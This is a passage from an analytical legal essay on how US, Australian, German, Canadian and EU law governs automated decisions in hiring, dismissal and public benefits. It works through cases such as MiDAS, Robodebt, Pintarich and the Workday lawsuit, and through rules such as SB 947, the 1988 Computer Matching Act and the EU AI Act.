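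An earlier CPPA draft also covered any output used as "a key factor" in a human's decision. The agency dropped this, so the final regulations set a single threshold, much as Article 22 does. The employment law firm Littler points out that employers can take their tools outside the rules entirely by making sure people are adequately involved in decisions.

Employers that remain covered by the rules must give notice, before using the tool, of how its output feeds into the decision. If a person takes part but doesn't meet the three conditions, the notice must describe what that person does, so a company whose reviewer only clicks "confirm" must disclose this. Afterwards, an applicant can ask what the system's logic is, what output it produced about her and how the company used that output.

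The regulations also give people a general right to opt out of automated decisions, but an employer can refuse to offer it for hiring if it uses the tool only to assess ability to do the job, and the tool works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. The exception doesn't require an outsider to confirm that the tool works. The applicant in 212th place can find out why the tool ranked her there, but she may have no right to have a person read her file.

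For promotion and dismissal, the employer must offer either the opt-out or an appeal to a person with authority to overturn the decision. The CPPA therefore protects applicants less than employees. This is understandable, because 450 opt-outs would force the company to do most of the reading it bought the tool to avoid, but it means protection is weakest in hiring, where software makes the most decisions.

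### Colorado: human review, if commercially reasonable

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, signed in May 2026, replaced a broader 2024 AI law that had never taken effect. Under the act, an output materially influences a decision if it is a "non-de minimis factor" and "affects the outcome", for example by ranking or scoring people. The act exempts tools that merely organise or present information for a human, but not rankings that influence the result, even if the vendor describes them as a way of organising information.

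The state's first draft of the rules fitted the case of the 450 even more closely. The draft would have presumed that a rank materially influenced a decision if the rank screened what the decision-maker saw and the result was consistent with it, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules For Its AI And Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026). The employer could rebut this presumption, but might need records showing that someone exercised independent judgement. A second draft in October moved closer to California's standard but kept a rebuttable presumption, according to National Law Review's *Revised Draft Rules for the Colorado ADMT Act and Conversational AI Act* (2026).

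Within 30 days of the decision, the employer must tell a rejected applicant what part the tool played. She can then ask to correct wrong data, though the Colorado General Assembly excluded opinions, predictions and scores from this right. She can also ask for "meaningful human review" by someone with authority to override the decision. The reviewer must be trained, must consider the available primary evidence, and must not "default to the system output". This last condition is unusual because it covers the reviewer's conduct as well as her powers. It is also hard to check, because a reviewer who always agrees with the tool may still be judging each case independently.

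The employer owes this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". If all 450 applicants asked for one and each review took 20 minutes, the company would need 150 hours, or about a month of one employee's time. If one in ten asked, it would need 15 hours. Under the final rules the state adopted on 19 November, a company that refuses a review must support its refusal with specific evidence, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). The relevant factors include the potential harm, the cost and whether qualified reviewers are available.

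Timing is a bigger problem for the applicant than cost. The August draft, as the law firm Duane Morris (2026) describes it, gave the employer 45 days to complete a review, barred the reviewer from using automated tools, and required a stay of the adverse outcome "where possible". With the 30 days allowed for the notice, an applicant who replied at once might wait 75 days for an answer. By then somebody else has probably started the job, and even a successful review may get her only a place on the next shortlist. A company could largely solve this by notifying the 450 as soon as the recruiter stops reading. Interviews would not have started, and adding a 51st file would take little work.

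These rights may not be enforceable for some time. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the 2024 law, and in April the US District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) gave it until 28 days after final rules are adopted, including rules under any replacement law, to ask for an injunction. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that the attorney general cannot enforce the act until 14 days after the court rules on that request. The order also protects companies from later penalties for violations during the waiting period, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, so an applicant whom a company ignores in January 2027 cannot sue under the act.

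### Dismissal: California's SB 947

A hiring tool harms applicants whose files no one reads, but an employer has good reason to read the file of a worker it plans to dismiss. If software ranks 500 warehouse workers by productivity and the company wants to dismiss the bottom ten, a manager has to read only ten files. Requiring a person to check each case therefore creates much less work for dismissals than for rejected applications.

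California's SB 947 increases safeguards in two steps as an employer relies more on an automated decision system. Under the final text, reproduced by the legislation tracker GovBuddy (*SB 947*, 2026), an employer may not "rely solely" on such a system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that "primarily relies" on the output must direct a person to corroborate the decision. If it relies on the output less heavily, neither rule applies.

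The employer may not use the output for the decision if the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, or if the employer can't corroborate it. This is a veto over the inference but not the consequence, because the employer can still dismiss the worker on other grounds. An employer that relied primarily on the system must also say so when it tells the worker its decision, and give her a person to contact.

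The statute is weakest in what it accepts as corroboration. The reviewer may use evaluations, personnel files or witness interviews, but she may instead use the data that produced the output. Suppose the system recorded a worker as idle for 40 minutes because her scanner had failed. A manager who checks the worker's score against the scanner log will find 40 idle minutes and confirm the score. A colleague who saw the worker report the fault could have corrected the mistake, but the statute doesn't require the manager to ask anyone.

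The bill became weaker in the legislature. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that earlier versions would have let workers sue for damages and obtain the last 12 months of their data. The final act lets them request only a description of the data and leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. Workers may still be able to claim civil penalties on the state's behalf, but a critic in the National Law Review (2026) points out that they can't recover lost wages or compensation for emotional distress under the act.

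The penalty is $500 per violation. If corroborating a dismissal costs $100 of a manager's time, the penalty alone deters an employer only when the chance of being caught exceeds one in five. Prosecutors can also seek punitive damages and legal fees, which makes the risk larger for an employer that dismisses many people without corroboration. The act also lets the Labor Commissioner order temporary relief to "maintain the status quo" during an investigation. This may matter more to the worker, because it could work as a stay and keep her in her job.

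### When the vendor does the rejecting

The laws above place most duties on the employer. Two American lawsuits concern whether the company that built the tool should also be held responsible for the rejections.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He said he had applied for more than a hundred jobs through its platform and been turned down every time. One rejection, he said, came in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied. Workday replied that its customers made the decisions. In July 2024 federal judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because employers had allegedly delegated to it their traditional task of rejecting candidates. She distinguished Workday's alleged role from that of a spreadsheet that only applies criteria an employer has set. In May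 2025 she provisionally allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed as a collective action for applicants aged 40 and over.

The 2024 ruling held that the theory was plausible if Mobley's allegations were true, but did not find that Workday had discriminated. The theory fits some tools better than others. Software that sends rejections has clearly taken over part of the employer's job. The tool that ranked the 500 sent no rejections, and its vendor could argue that the company was free to open every file. That argument is weaker if the vendor knew, or advertised, that its customers would read only the top tenth.

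The Colorado General Assembly answered part of this question by statute. In a discrimination case, a developer can be liable if the employer used the tool as the developer intended and the tool materially influenced the decision. The court decides how much of the fault belongs to each. A contract that shifts to one party the other's liability for its own part in the discrimination is generally void, so a large vendor can't simply make its customers pay for its mistakes. Dividing fault seems a better way to handle the 450 than asking which single company rejected them, because the vendor chose the order and the employer chose where to stop.

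The other lawsuit, filed in California in January 2026, concerns Eightfold, whose software scores applicants from 0 to 5 on how well they match a job. Two applicants claim that these scores are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the law that governs credit bureaus. They allege that Eightfold compiles information about people from outside their applications. The company says that it uses data candidates have shared or its customers have provided, and that it doesn't scrape social media. The source of the data matters because a firm that gathers and evaluates information about people for others looks much like a credit bureau, while one that only processes an employer's own files looks more like an ordinary software supplier.

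If the applicants are right, the 450 would be entitled to see their reports before being rejected, a right that none of the newer laws gives them. An employer that intends to reject someone because of a consumer report must generally first send her a copy and a summary of her rights. The company would have to send 450 reports and leave a reasonable time for replies while the post was still open. Applicants could also sue, and for wilful violations a court can award each of them $100 to $1,000 without proof of loss. The total for the 450 would be $45,000 to $450,000 for a single vacancy.

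### Is "primarily" too easy to evade?

An analysis in the National Law Review (2026) notes that SB 947 doesn't define "primarily". The law firm Fisher Phillips had already complained that an earlier bill left the difference between "primarily" and "solely" unclear. An employer could tell managers to mention a second factor in every file and say the score was never the main one.

New York's experience suggests that defining the word more precisely would not be enough. The city's rules are quite exact about weights, so an employer can stay outside the law by giving the score no more weight than the interview. But New York does not require the employer to prove that it did so. SB 947 combines the vague word with a reversed burden of proof. Once someone shows that a system was used for the decision, the employer must show either that it did not primarily rely on the system, or that it corroborated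 the decision and gave notice. A manager's note that mentions "attitude" would be poor evidence if every worker the system flagged had the same note.

Employers could produce better evidence by experiment. Suppose managers review 100 past cases that the system flagged, with the scores visible, and choose dismissal in 80. A comparable group reviews the same files without the scores and chooses dismissal in 30. The score then accounts for 50 of the 80 dismissals. That is more than half, so the first group relied "primarily" on the score in the ordinary sense of the word. Labour regulators could ask large employers to run this test, and an employer that declined would find it harder to meet its burden of proof.

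Burdens of proof have already changed results in Europe. In 2021 an Amsterdam court accepted Uber's account that its staff had investigated drivers before deactivating them for alleged fraud. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that ruling in April 2023 because Uber hadn't proved its account. In a parallel case, the court ordered Uber's competitor Ola to explain how it used drivers' "fraud probability scores". The Uber drivers did not quickly get what they had asked for, and in October 2023 a lower court found that Uber had not fully complied with the appeal court's order against it and owed 584,000 euros in penalties.

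The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 avoids much of the problem by making duties depend on the severity of the consequence instead. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. It covers people who work through digital platforms, whether or not they are employees, and applies to systems that take or support decisions. A worker can ask for an explanation of any such decision that significantly affects her. If the platform suspends her account or refuses to pay her, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect and answer a request for review within two weeks. Any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account "shall be taken by a human being".

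Under this approach, a person must decide on any termination, so a platform gains nothing by arguing that it relied only slightly on a score. The platform could still employ someone just to click "confirm". The directive tries to prevent this by requiring that the people who oversee the system have the competence and authority to override it, and by protecting them from dismissal or discipline for doing so. The protection matters because a reviewer who fears for her job is unlikely to overrule the software often, a problem that definitions of reliance don't address. The directive doesn't help a warehouse employee whose manager uses similar software, since she doesn't work through a platform.

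## The view that only legislation can give an output legal force: public benefits

Unlike employers and banks, which may generally do anything the law does not forbid, a government agency may stop a pension or demand a repayment only where a law gives it that power. Many public lawyers therefore conclude that the output of an agency's software, however accurate, binds a claimant only if a statute makes it binding and the agency has followed a fair procedure.

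### Why an agency needs a statute

Suppose a statute lets the director of a benefits agency stop a payment when the claimant's income exceeds a limit. The agency installs a program that estimates incomes and stops payments automatically. The legislature gave this power to the director, who has in effect passed it to the program. On this view, the stop has no legal force, even if the claimant did earn too much.

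Defenders of this view have a political reason for requiring legislation. An agency that acts on estimates will stop some payments to people who are entitled to them and continue some to people who are not, and somebody has to choose the balance between these errors. A lender can base that choice on its profit margins, but in a public programme, defenders want it made by people who answer to voters. They also note that a claimant has no other welfare agency to turn to, whereas a borrower can try another bank.

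*Atkins v. Parker* (1985) arose after Congress reduced a food stamp deduction from 20 to 18 per cent of earnings, which lowered many households' benefits. The US Supreme Court held that the households had no right to individual hearings about the reduction, because the legislative process had already given them all the process they were due. An agency that revises its software can similarly reduce thousands of people's benefits, but without a hearing or a vote by Congress on the change.

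In 2016, for example, Arkansas's human services department began using an algorithm to set disabled people's hours of home care. Nurses had previously set these hours by judgement, and many people lost hours after the change. A state judge struck down the new rule in 2018 because the department had not properly notified the public before adopting it, and he did not need to decide how many hours anyone needed.

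A legislature can also authorise a bad system, perhaps in a single sentence that nobody debates, so the view has a second part about how the agency treats the claimant before it acts.

### A hearing before the payment stops

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court reviewed how New York City ended welfare payments. The city gave recipients seven days' notice and let them object in writing, but they could appear in person only after the money had stopped. The court held that the Constitution's guarantee of due process requires a hearing before payments end. The recipient must receive adequate notice of the reasons and be able to speak, present evidence, question hostile witnesses and bring a lawyer. An impartial official must then decide based on the law and the evidence presented at the hearing, and state the reasons.

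The court was mainly concerned about what happens to an eligible person while she waits for a hearing. If she has no money for food, she can't wait, and having to look for food makes it harder for her to fight the agency. The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No* (2026) describes the case of Omega Young, a cancer patient in Indiana who missed an appointment while in hospital. The state's automated system cut off her benefits for missing it, and she won her appeal the day after she died.

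*Goldberg* in effect imposes a stay, since the recipient keeps her benefit until the hearing is over. It protects people who already receive benefits. The Supreme Court has never squarely held that first-time applicants have the same constitutional protection, although they may be just as poor.

Six years later, the court declined to extend the rule to Social Security disability benefits. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) it set out three factors for deciding how much procedure due process requires:

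- the private interest at stake;
- the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly deprive someone of it, and how far an additional safeguard would reduce that risk;
- the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard.

The court reasoned that disability benefits, unlike welfare, do not depend on poverty, so recipients may have other resources. It also considered doctors' written reports a more reliable basis for a decision than a caseworker's opinion of someone's honesty. It therefore concluded that a hearing after the payments stopped was enough. Justice Brennan dissented, pointing out that the Eldridges had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and that the whole family was sleeping in one bed.

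The test can help people who face automated systems, because the court wanted judges to assess the risk of error across the general run of cases, not from rare exceptions. When software applies one mistaken rule to everyone, the error affects the general run of cases. But the third factor helps the agency, which can argue that it cannot afford 20,000 hearings for the 20,000 flags its system produced. Neither side can be sure of the answer until a court weighs the factors. Congress settled the matter in advance for one common type of inference.

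### Verify, notify, wait

In the late 1970s, federal agencies began comparing computer files, such as welfare lists and payrolls, to find people who were claiming benefits improperly. The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 let agencies continue, but it prohibits them from cutting anyone's benefits because of a match alone. The Congressional Research Service's *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection* summarises the agencies' duties as verifying the information, notifying the person and giving her a chance to contest it.

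Suppose a match finds $9,000 in a savings account under the name of a claimant whose programme allows her $2,000 in savings. The agency must first verify this independently, which the Act defines as investigating and confirming the specific facts it means to rely on. These include, where applicable, the amount, whether she actually had access to the money for her own use, and when she had it. If the account is her mother's and she is a signatory only to pay her mother's bills, the match has the correct name and amount, but the money is not her savings.

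If the agency still thinks she has too much money, it must send her its findings and tell her how to contest them. It must then wait until the programme's response period ends, or 30 days if the programme has none, before it may suspend, reduce or end her benefit, issue a final denial of an application, or take other adverse action because of the match.

The 1988 Act separates inference from consequence more clearly than any other statute discussed so far. A match is enough to start an investigation but not to stop a payment. The Act's definition of verification also makes the check harder to fake. California's SB 947 lets a manager corroborate a dismissal with the same data that produced the output, while the 1988 Act directs the agency to facts about the claimant that a match often can't establish. However, the Act does not require a person to do the verifying. An agency could ask the bank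 electronically, so the Act would not fully satisfy a supporter of human decisions.

The agencies that exchange records must also sign a written agreement stating their legal authority, their purpose and the savings they expect. Each federal agency involved has a Data Integrity Board, made up of senior officials, that must approve the agreement.

Two exceptions let an agency act sooner. The board can waive independent verification if it has a high degree of confidence that the data are accurate, and the data cover only a person's identity and the benefits another federal programme has paid her. An agency may also act during the notice period if waiting could threaten public health or safety.

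The Act also exempts matches for statistical research and security clearances. The text published by the Department of Justice further excludes matches for tax administration and certain law enforcement matches made after an investigation of a named person has begun. Since 2016 the Act has not covered matches by inspectors general, the officials who look for fraud in federal programmes. An agency may generally compare its own files with each other, unless it aims to penalise federal staff.

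The exception for an agency's own files is the hardest to justify, because a wrong income figure is no more reliable when both files belong to the same agency. The Act also applies only when at least one set of records is federal, so it does not cover a state that compares only its own files. Even the agencies it covers disagree about its scope. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, attributed this disagreement partly to unclear guidance from the White House budget office.

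### Whose decision is it?

The 1988 Act restricts what may follow from an inference. Other countries have concentrated on when a computer may take the decision itself.

Australian statutes often use a legal fiction that treats a computer program's decision as an official's own. For example, section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 lets the Secretary, who heads the responsible department, arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and deems those decisions to be the Secretary's. OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), from the office that drafts Australia's federal bills, advises that a system needs express legislative authority to make an administrative decision, and that the provision granting it should normally name, by position or title, the person with ultimate responsibility.

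The fiction gives a claimant a decision to appeal against and an official who must answer for it. But the official may not have considered her case, and a Secretary with hundreds of thousands of claimants could not consider every case. OPC therefore tells agencies to take advice before automating decisions that involve discretion or judgement, such as whether someone has made reasonable efforts.

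*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) shows what can happen without such a provision. A tax officer had used a template to generate a letter to Mr Pintarich, who owed tax and interest. The letter said that the tax office would accept about 839,000 Australian dollars, including interest. He borrowed the money and paid. The tax office then told him that he still owed interest because nobody had decided to waive it.

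Two of the three judges on the Full Federal Court agreed with the tax office. They held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it, and that no official had reached the conclusion expressed in the letter. Justice Kerr dissented. Huggins, in *Addressing Disconnection*, quotes his remark that complex decisions without human mental processes were "rapidly becoming unexceptional", and argues that the ruling leaves a gap between the law's idea of a decision and what agencies now do.

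The ruling strictly applies the view that an output has no force of its own, and it harmed a citizen who had relied on the output. If the letter had imposed a penalty, Mr Pintarich might have welcomed the finding that it was not a decision. But he might then have found it difficult to challenge, because judicial review of decisions requires a decision. A deeming provision avoids both problems by treating the output as an official's decision, even though no official made it.

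In Germany, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, lets an authority issue an administrative act entirely by machine only if a legal provision allows this and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. An authority could therefore automate a fee that depends only on a vehicle's weight, but not a decision on whether hardship justifies waiving it.

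Germany has a separate rule for social benefits. Section 31a of the tenth book of the Social Code permits full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. It also requires the agency to consider relevant facts the claimant supplies that the automated procedure would miss. The agency should therefore consider a claimant's explanation that she missed a deadline because she was in hospital, even if the form has no box for it. The difficulty is that a program may have to recognise that her case needs an official.

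Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, sorts systems into four impact levels based on the effects they could have, from minor and easy to reverse to severe and permanent. A department answers a questionnaire to determine its system's level. A system at level I or II may decide without direct human involvement, but at levels III and IV a person must make the final decision.

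Impact is worth measuring, but it varies more between people than between systems. A two-week interruption in a benefit is brief and reversible for someone with savings, but may lead to eviction for someone without them. The directive is also a government policy, not a statute. It can stop a department from automating a decision, but it does not give the department the power to make that decision.

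### Michigan: from a mismatch to a fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS in October 2013. One of its jobs was to find people who had claimed benefits while they were earning.

The system first compared claimants' reports with their employers' reports. Employers report wages by the quarter, and claimants who later sued alleged that the system spread these wages evenly across the weeks. Suppose a woman earned $5,200 in the first six weeks of a quarter, lost her job and claimed $300 a week for the remaining seven. Spread over thirteen weeks, her wages come to $400 a week, so she appears to have been working throughout her claim.

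The system then sent her a questionnaire, often to an online account that people had stopped checking once their benefits ended. One question was whether she had intentionally provided false information. If she did not reply within ten days, or if she ticked the wrong answer, the system determined that she had committed fraud. The agency could then demand the $2,100 in benefits plus a penalty of four times that amount, for a total of $10,500 before interest. It collected these debts by seizing tax refunds and part of people's wages.

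Each step needed a stronger inference than the data could support. A mismatch between two records doesn't show that the claimant's is the wrong one, and even a claimant who did under-report her wages may have misunderstood the form. Fraud requires intent, which the system inferred when a claimant didn't respond.

The state later reviewed 22,427 findings that the system had made without human involvement before August 2015, and found no fraud in 20,965 of them (93 per cent). It found that about 44 per cent of the findings in which staff had played some part were wrong. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so comparing these rates does not show how many mistakes the staff prevented. However, the 44 per cent error rate suggests that involving staff did not make the findings reliable.

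The 1988 Act did not apply where Michigan compared only its own wage and claims files, so the claimants relied on due process instead. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court let their claims against agency officials proceed because earlier cases had clearly established a right not to have money taken without adequate notice or a chance to be heard. Michigan's Supreme Court held in 2022 that claimants could sue the agency for damages under the state constitution, and the state agreed to pay $20 million. That would be about $950 for each of the 20,965 people in the review, before lawyers' fees.

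### Australia: from a yearly income to a fortnightly debt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015 and expanded in 2016, made a similar mistake by averaging income over time. Income support in Australia depends on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office held annual figures. When these did not match the income a person had reported, she had to explain the difference. If she did not, the scheme divided her annual income by 26 and treated the result as her income in every fortnight.

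Suppose the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of earnings above $100. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job and claims the full benefit for the other half. She earns $26,000 over the year, an average of $1,000 a fortnight.

| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
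| Averaged earnings | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | Not claimed | $500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | Not claimed | $50 |
| Alleged overpayment | $0 | $450 |

Over thirteen fortnights the alleged overpayment comes to $5,850, although she was entitled to every dollar. The scheme could add a 10 per cent recovery fee, raising the demand to $6,435, almost all of the $6,500 she received.

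Averaging could also make mistakes in a claimant's favour. If a claimant received the full benefit all year but earned an unreported $200 in every second fortnight, her average would be $100, and the calculation would miss an overpayment of $50 in each of those thirteen fortnights. Averaging is accurate for people with steady incomes, who are the least likely to move in and out of unemployment.

The scheme also reversed the burden of proof. Officials previously asked employers for missing details, but the scheme left claimants to find payslips that could be several years old. America's 1988 Act requires an agency to confirm "the period or periods when the individual actually had" the income. An agency that followed that rule would have had to find out which fortnights the woman worked, and would then have found no debt.

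Section 6A did not make the scheme lawful, because it only allowed a computer to make decisions that the Secretary could lawfully make, and the Secretary had no power to raise a debt from an average that did not show an overpayment. Lawyers in the social services department had warned in 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the legislation, but the government went ahead without changing the legislation. In 2019 the government conceded in court that one such debt, against Deanna Amato, was invalid. The Federal Court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least 1.76 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* notes that a royal commission reached the same conclusion about the law in 2023.

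### When "must" became "may"

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework penalises people on income support who do not meet requirements such as attending appointments and applying for jobs. After repeated failures, an official considered whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the official recorded that the person had none, the computer cancelled the payment.

Until April 2022 the statute required this, providing that in these circumstances the Secretary "must" reduce or cancel the payment. Parliament then replaced "must" with "may", so the official also had to ask whether cancellation was appropriate. It might not be if, for example, someone missed a morning appointment without an excuse but turned up the same afternoon. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that nobody asked this question. The agencies did not change the software,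 which kept cancelling payments as soon as an official recorded that there was no excuse.

A person therefore took part in every one of these cases but had authority only over the finding, while the software supplied the consequence. According to the Ombudsman, 964 people lost their payments this way before the employment department paused the cancellations in July 2024. Another 45 lost theirs through a related provision after the pause, and Information Age combines the two groups for a total of 1,009.

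The mistake began because the department's policy staff thought its lawyers knew that the system cancelled payments automatically, while the lawyers thought the policy staff understood what the new word meant. The department told the Ombudsman that it had planned no changes because it had intended the amendment to reflect existing practice. But an agency's intention does not entitle it to keep its old practice once Parliament has enacted something else. The deeming provision could attribute a decision to the Secretary, but it could not supply the consideration of the person's circumstances that the new wording required.

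A second error affected more people. Someone whose payment is on hold has four weeks to get back in touch with employment services before the employment department (DEWR) may cancel the payment. According to DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for not meeting a ‘reconnection requirement’ within 4 weeks*, the system had been using the wrong dates to count those weeks since December 2020, and the department discovered the problem in September 2024. Economic Justice Australia, which represents community legal centres, estimates that about 310,000 people had payments cancelled illegally.

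The department has argued that many of these people may have lost nothing. In DEWR's *Secretary statement on progress under the Targeted Compliance Framework Integrity Assurance program*, its head wrote that staff contacted people up to four times before cancellation, and that a large majority of those who did not reconnect reported having a job three months later. This matters for compensation, since people who have started work may not need the benefit. But it is a poor defence of the cancellations' legality, because the four weeks were a condition of the power to cancel. The overall figure also does not show what happened to people who were ill or homeless.

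Cancellations under the four-week rule resumed on 26 October 2026, after the department corrected the dates and rewrote its notices. The Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return*, objected that the cancellations happen without human oversight. In explaining the process, the department gives the deadlines but does not say whether an official makes the final decision. Penalties for persistent failures remain on hold until early 2027, and DEWR promised in *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) that human decision-makers will then consider circumstances such as domestic violence and the risk of homelessness.

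In 2022, Parliament also ordered the Secretary to adopt a Digital Protections Framework, a set of safeguards for people who use online employment services. DEWR consulted on a draft in September 2026, more than four years later. A statute can withhold authority from an output, but the agency still has to read the statute and rebuild its system, and DEWR did neither for more than two years.

### New rules in Australia and the United States

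The Australian government accepted the royal commission's recommendation of a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. Public consultation ended in January 2025. By November 2026 the Attorney-General's Department had not announced when it would publish a draft, according to the Vietnamese news report *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (Tin Tức).

Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill in September 2026. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) summarises its main provisions. The bill would generally prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements. It would also require notice, explanations, a public register of systems, and a way for officials to override high-risk systems. It would not itself authorise any automation, so an agency would still need a power from another statute.

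The government has proposed wider automation in disability support. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported in July 2026 on a bill that would let computers make "evaluative determinations", which include exercising a discretion and forming a state of mind. Parliament would then be supplying by statute the mental process that the judges in *Pintarich* could not find. Anyone who holds that legislation alone is enough to give an output legal force would have to accept the result. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, objected that the bill provides too few safeguards and would make automated decisions harder to review.

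The same problem has already arisen in care for older people. Since November 2025, assessors have entered information about a person's needs into a tool that determines her level of support at home. They cannot change its answer, even when they think it is clinically wrong. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair* reports that the Ombudsman criticised the tool in October 2026 and asked for a change in the law so that assessors can correct it. The rules themselves prevented a human override, not a program that ignored them, so the defect can only be one of fairness. A supporter of this view therefore needs both halves of it.

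Claimants also can't question a program's authority unless they know it was involved. IDM reports that only 4 of 23 federal agencies with statutory power to automate decisions disclosed that they did so. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's privacy law must describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions that programs make or substantially inform, according to Legal 500's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* (2026). These general descriptions do not tell a claimant that a program stopped her payment.

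A White House budget office memorandum of April 2025, M-25-21, regulates US federal agencies' use of AI. It treats a system as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal, material or similarly significant effects. Agencies had a year to test such systems, assess and monitor their effects, train their operators, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. They must stop using a system that does not comply, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver.

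This memorandum covers more kinds of inference than the 1988 Act, including predictions that involve no matching of records, but it protects claimants less firmly. A later administration can withdraw it without Congress's approval, and claimants generally can't enforce it in court. It also dropped its 2024 predecessor's requirement to notify people when AI had contributed to an adverse decision. It does not require an agency to keep paying claimants while they appeal. It also does not govern a state agency's own system, so it would not have stopped MiDAS.

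### Does checking every case cost too much?

Agencies can fairly object that verifying a match takes officials' time, which costs money. Meanwhile, the agency keeps paying people who are not entitled to benefits, and it may never recover those payments. Coglianese's case for automation also applies here, since officials make mistakes too.

The *Mathews* factors allow a rough calculation. Suppose verifying a flag costs $40. The agency pays $200 a week during a four-week notice period and later recovers half of what it overpays, so waiting costs it $400 for each person who is not entitled. Cutting off someone who is entitled does $2,000 worth of harm through missed rent, late fees and hunger. If a share *e* of the flags are wrong and verification catches all of them, verification is worthwhile when 2,000*e* exceeds 40 + 400(1 − *e*), which happens when *e* is above about 18 per cent.

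At MiDAS's error rate of 93 per cent, verification would prevent $1,860 of harm per flag and cost $68. If only one flag in a hundred were wrong, it would prevent $20 of harm and cost $436. The objection therefore succeeds against a rule that makes no exceptions. The 1988 Act partly accommodates it by letting a board waive verification for another programme's payment records when the board is confident that they are accurate. A legislature that put the harm of a wrong flag at $5,000 would require verification whenever more than about 8 per cent of flags were wrong. A legislature is better placed to set the harm figure than an agency trying to save money.

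An agency also has to know its error rate before it can claim that checking is unnecessary. Verifying a random sample of a hundred flags would cost $4,000 in this example. At MiDAS's error rate, a sample that size would have turned up about 93 mistakes, and Michigan could have found the problem before it seized anyone's wages.

Delay is a more serious objection for first-time applicants, who have no payment to keep while officials check their claims. A statute could let software approve straightforward applications at once and reserve refusals for officials. According to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*, Chaney herself accepts that automation can process routine, rule-based decisions faster and free staff for complex ones. Some quick approvals would be mistaken, and to recover the money, the agency would need to establish what each person earned and when, which is the work the government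 tried to avoid by using Robodebt.

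## The view that oversight should be built into risky systems: the EU AI Act

The Australian officials whose findings led to cancelled payments or too little home care could not change what the software did with those findings, so more careful officials would have made little difference.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, therefore starts earlier. It imposes duties on the *provider*, the organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market, and on the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it. The main duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the systems discussed here.

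### Why start with the builder?

A loan officer who wants to reconsider a refusal depends on whoever built the software. She needs to know which facts lowered the score and for what kinds of applicants the model is unreliable, and she needs to be able to enter a different result. If the software only lets her confirm the refusal, a bank policy calling for independent judgement doesn't give her the power to exercise it. The European Commission adds on its page *AI Act* that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a result, which makes it hard to tell whether someone was unfairly disadvantaged in a hiring decision or a claim for benefits.

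Starting with the builder can also be cheaper. If a vendor spends 500,000 euros on an override function and a display of reasons, and sells the system to 250 employers, the work costs 2,000 euros per employer. A single employer could hardly commission it for that price. The vendor can also test the system better. An employer that hires ten people a year can't tell whether a ranking disadvantages women, but a vendor with results from 250 employers may be able to.

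The Act gives duties to the deployer as well as the builder, because the builder can't ensure oversight alone. An override function is little use to an officer who has three minutes for each file.

### Which uses are high-risk

The heaviest duties cover "high-risk" systems. Some of these are safety components of products such as medical devices and lifts. The others have a use that appears in Annex III, a closed list covering eight areas, from border control to education. Three of its entries concern the decisions discussed so far:

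- **Recruitment and worker management.** This includes filtering applications, evaluating candidates, monitoring performance, and decisions on promotion or dismissal.
- **Public benefits.** This covers assessing who is eligible for essential benefits and services, and granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming them.
- **Creditworthiness.** This covers evaluating a person's creditworthiness or producing a credit score, except to detect financial fraud.

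Whether a system is high-risk under the AI Act depends on the purpose its provider intends for it. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement does not affect whether a use falls within Annex III. A lender whose officers genuinely decide each case is outside Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts solely automated decisions, but its scoring system is still high-risk under the AI Act. Hiring someone only to confirm the system's outputs would not change that classification either. A vendor also cannot avoid the classification by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its marketing promotes them, according to the general part of the draft.

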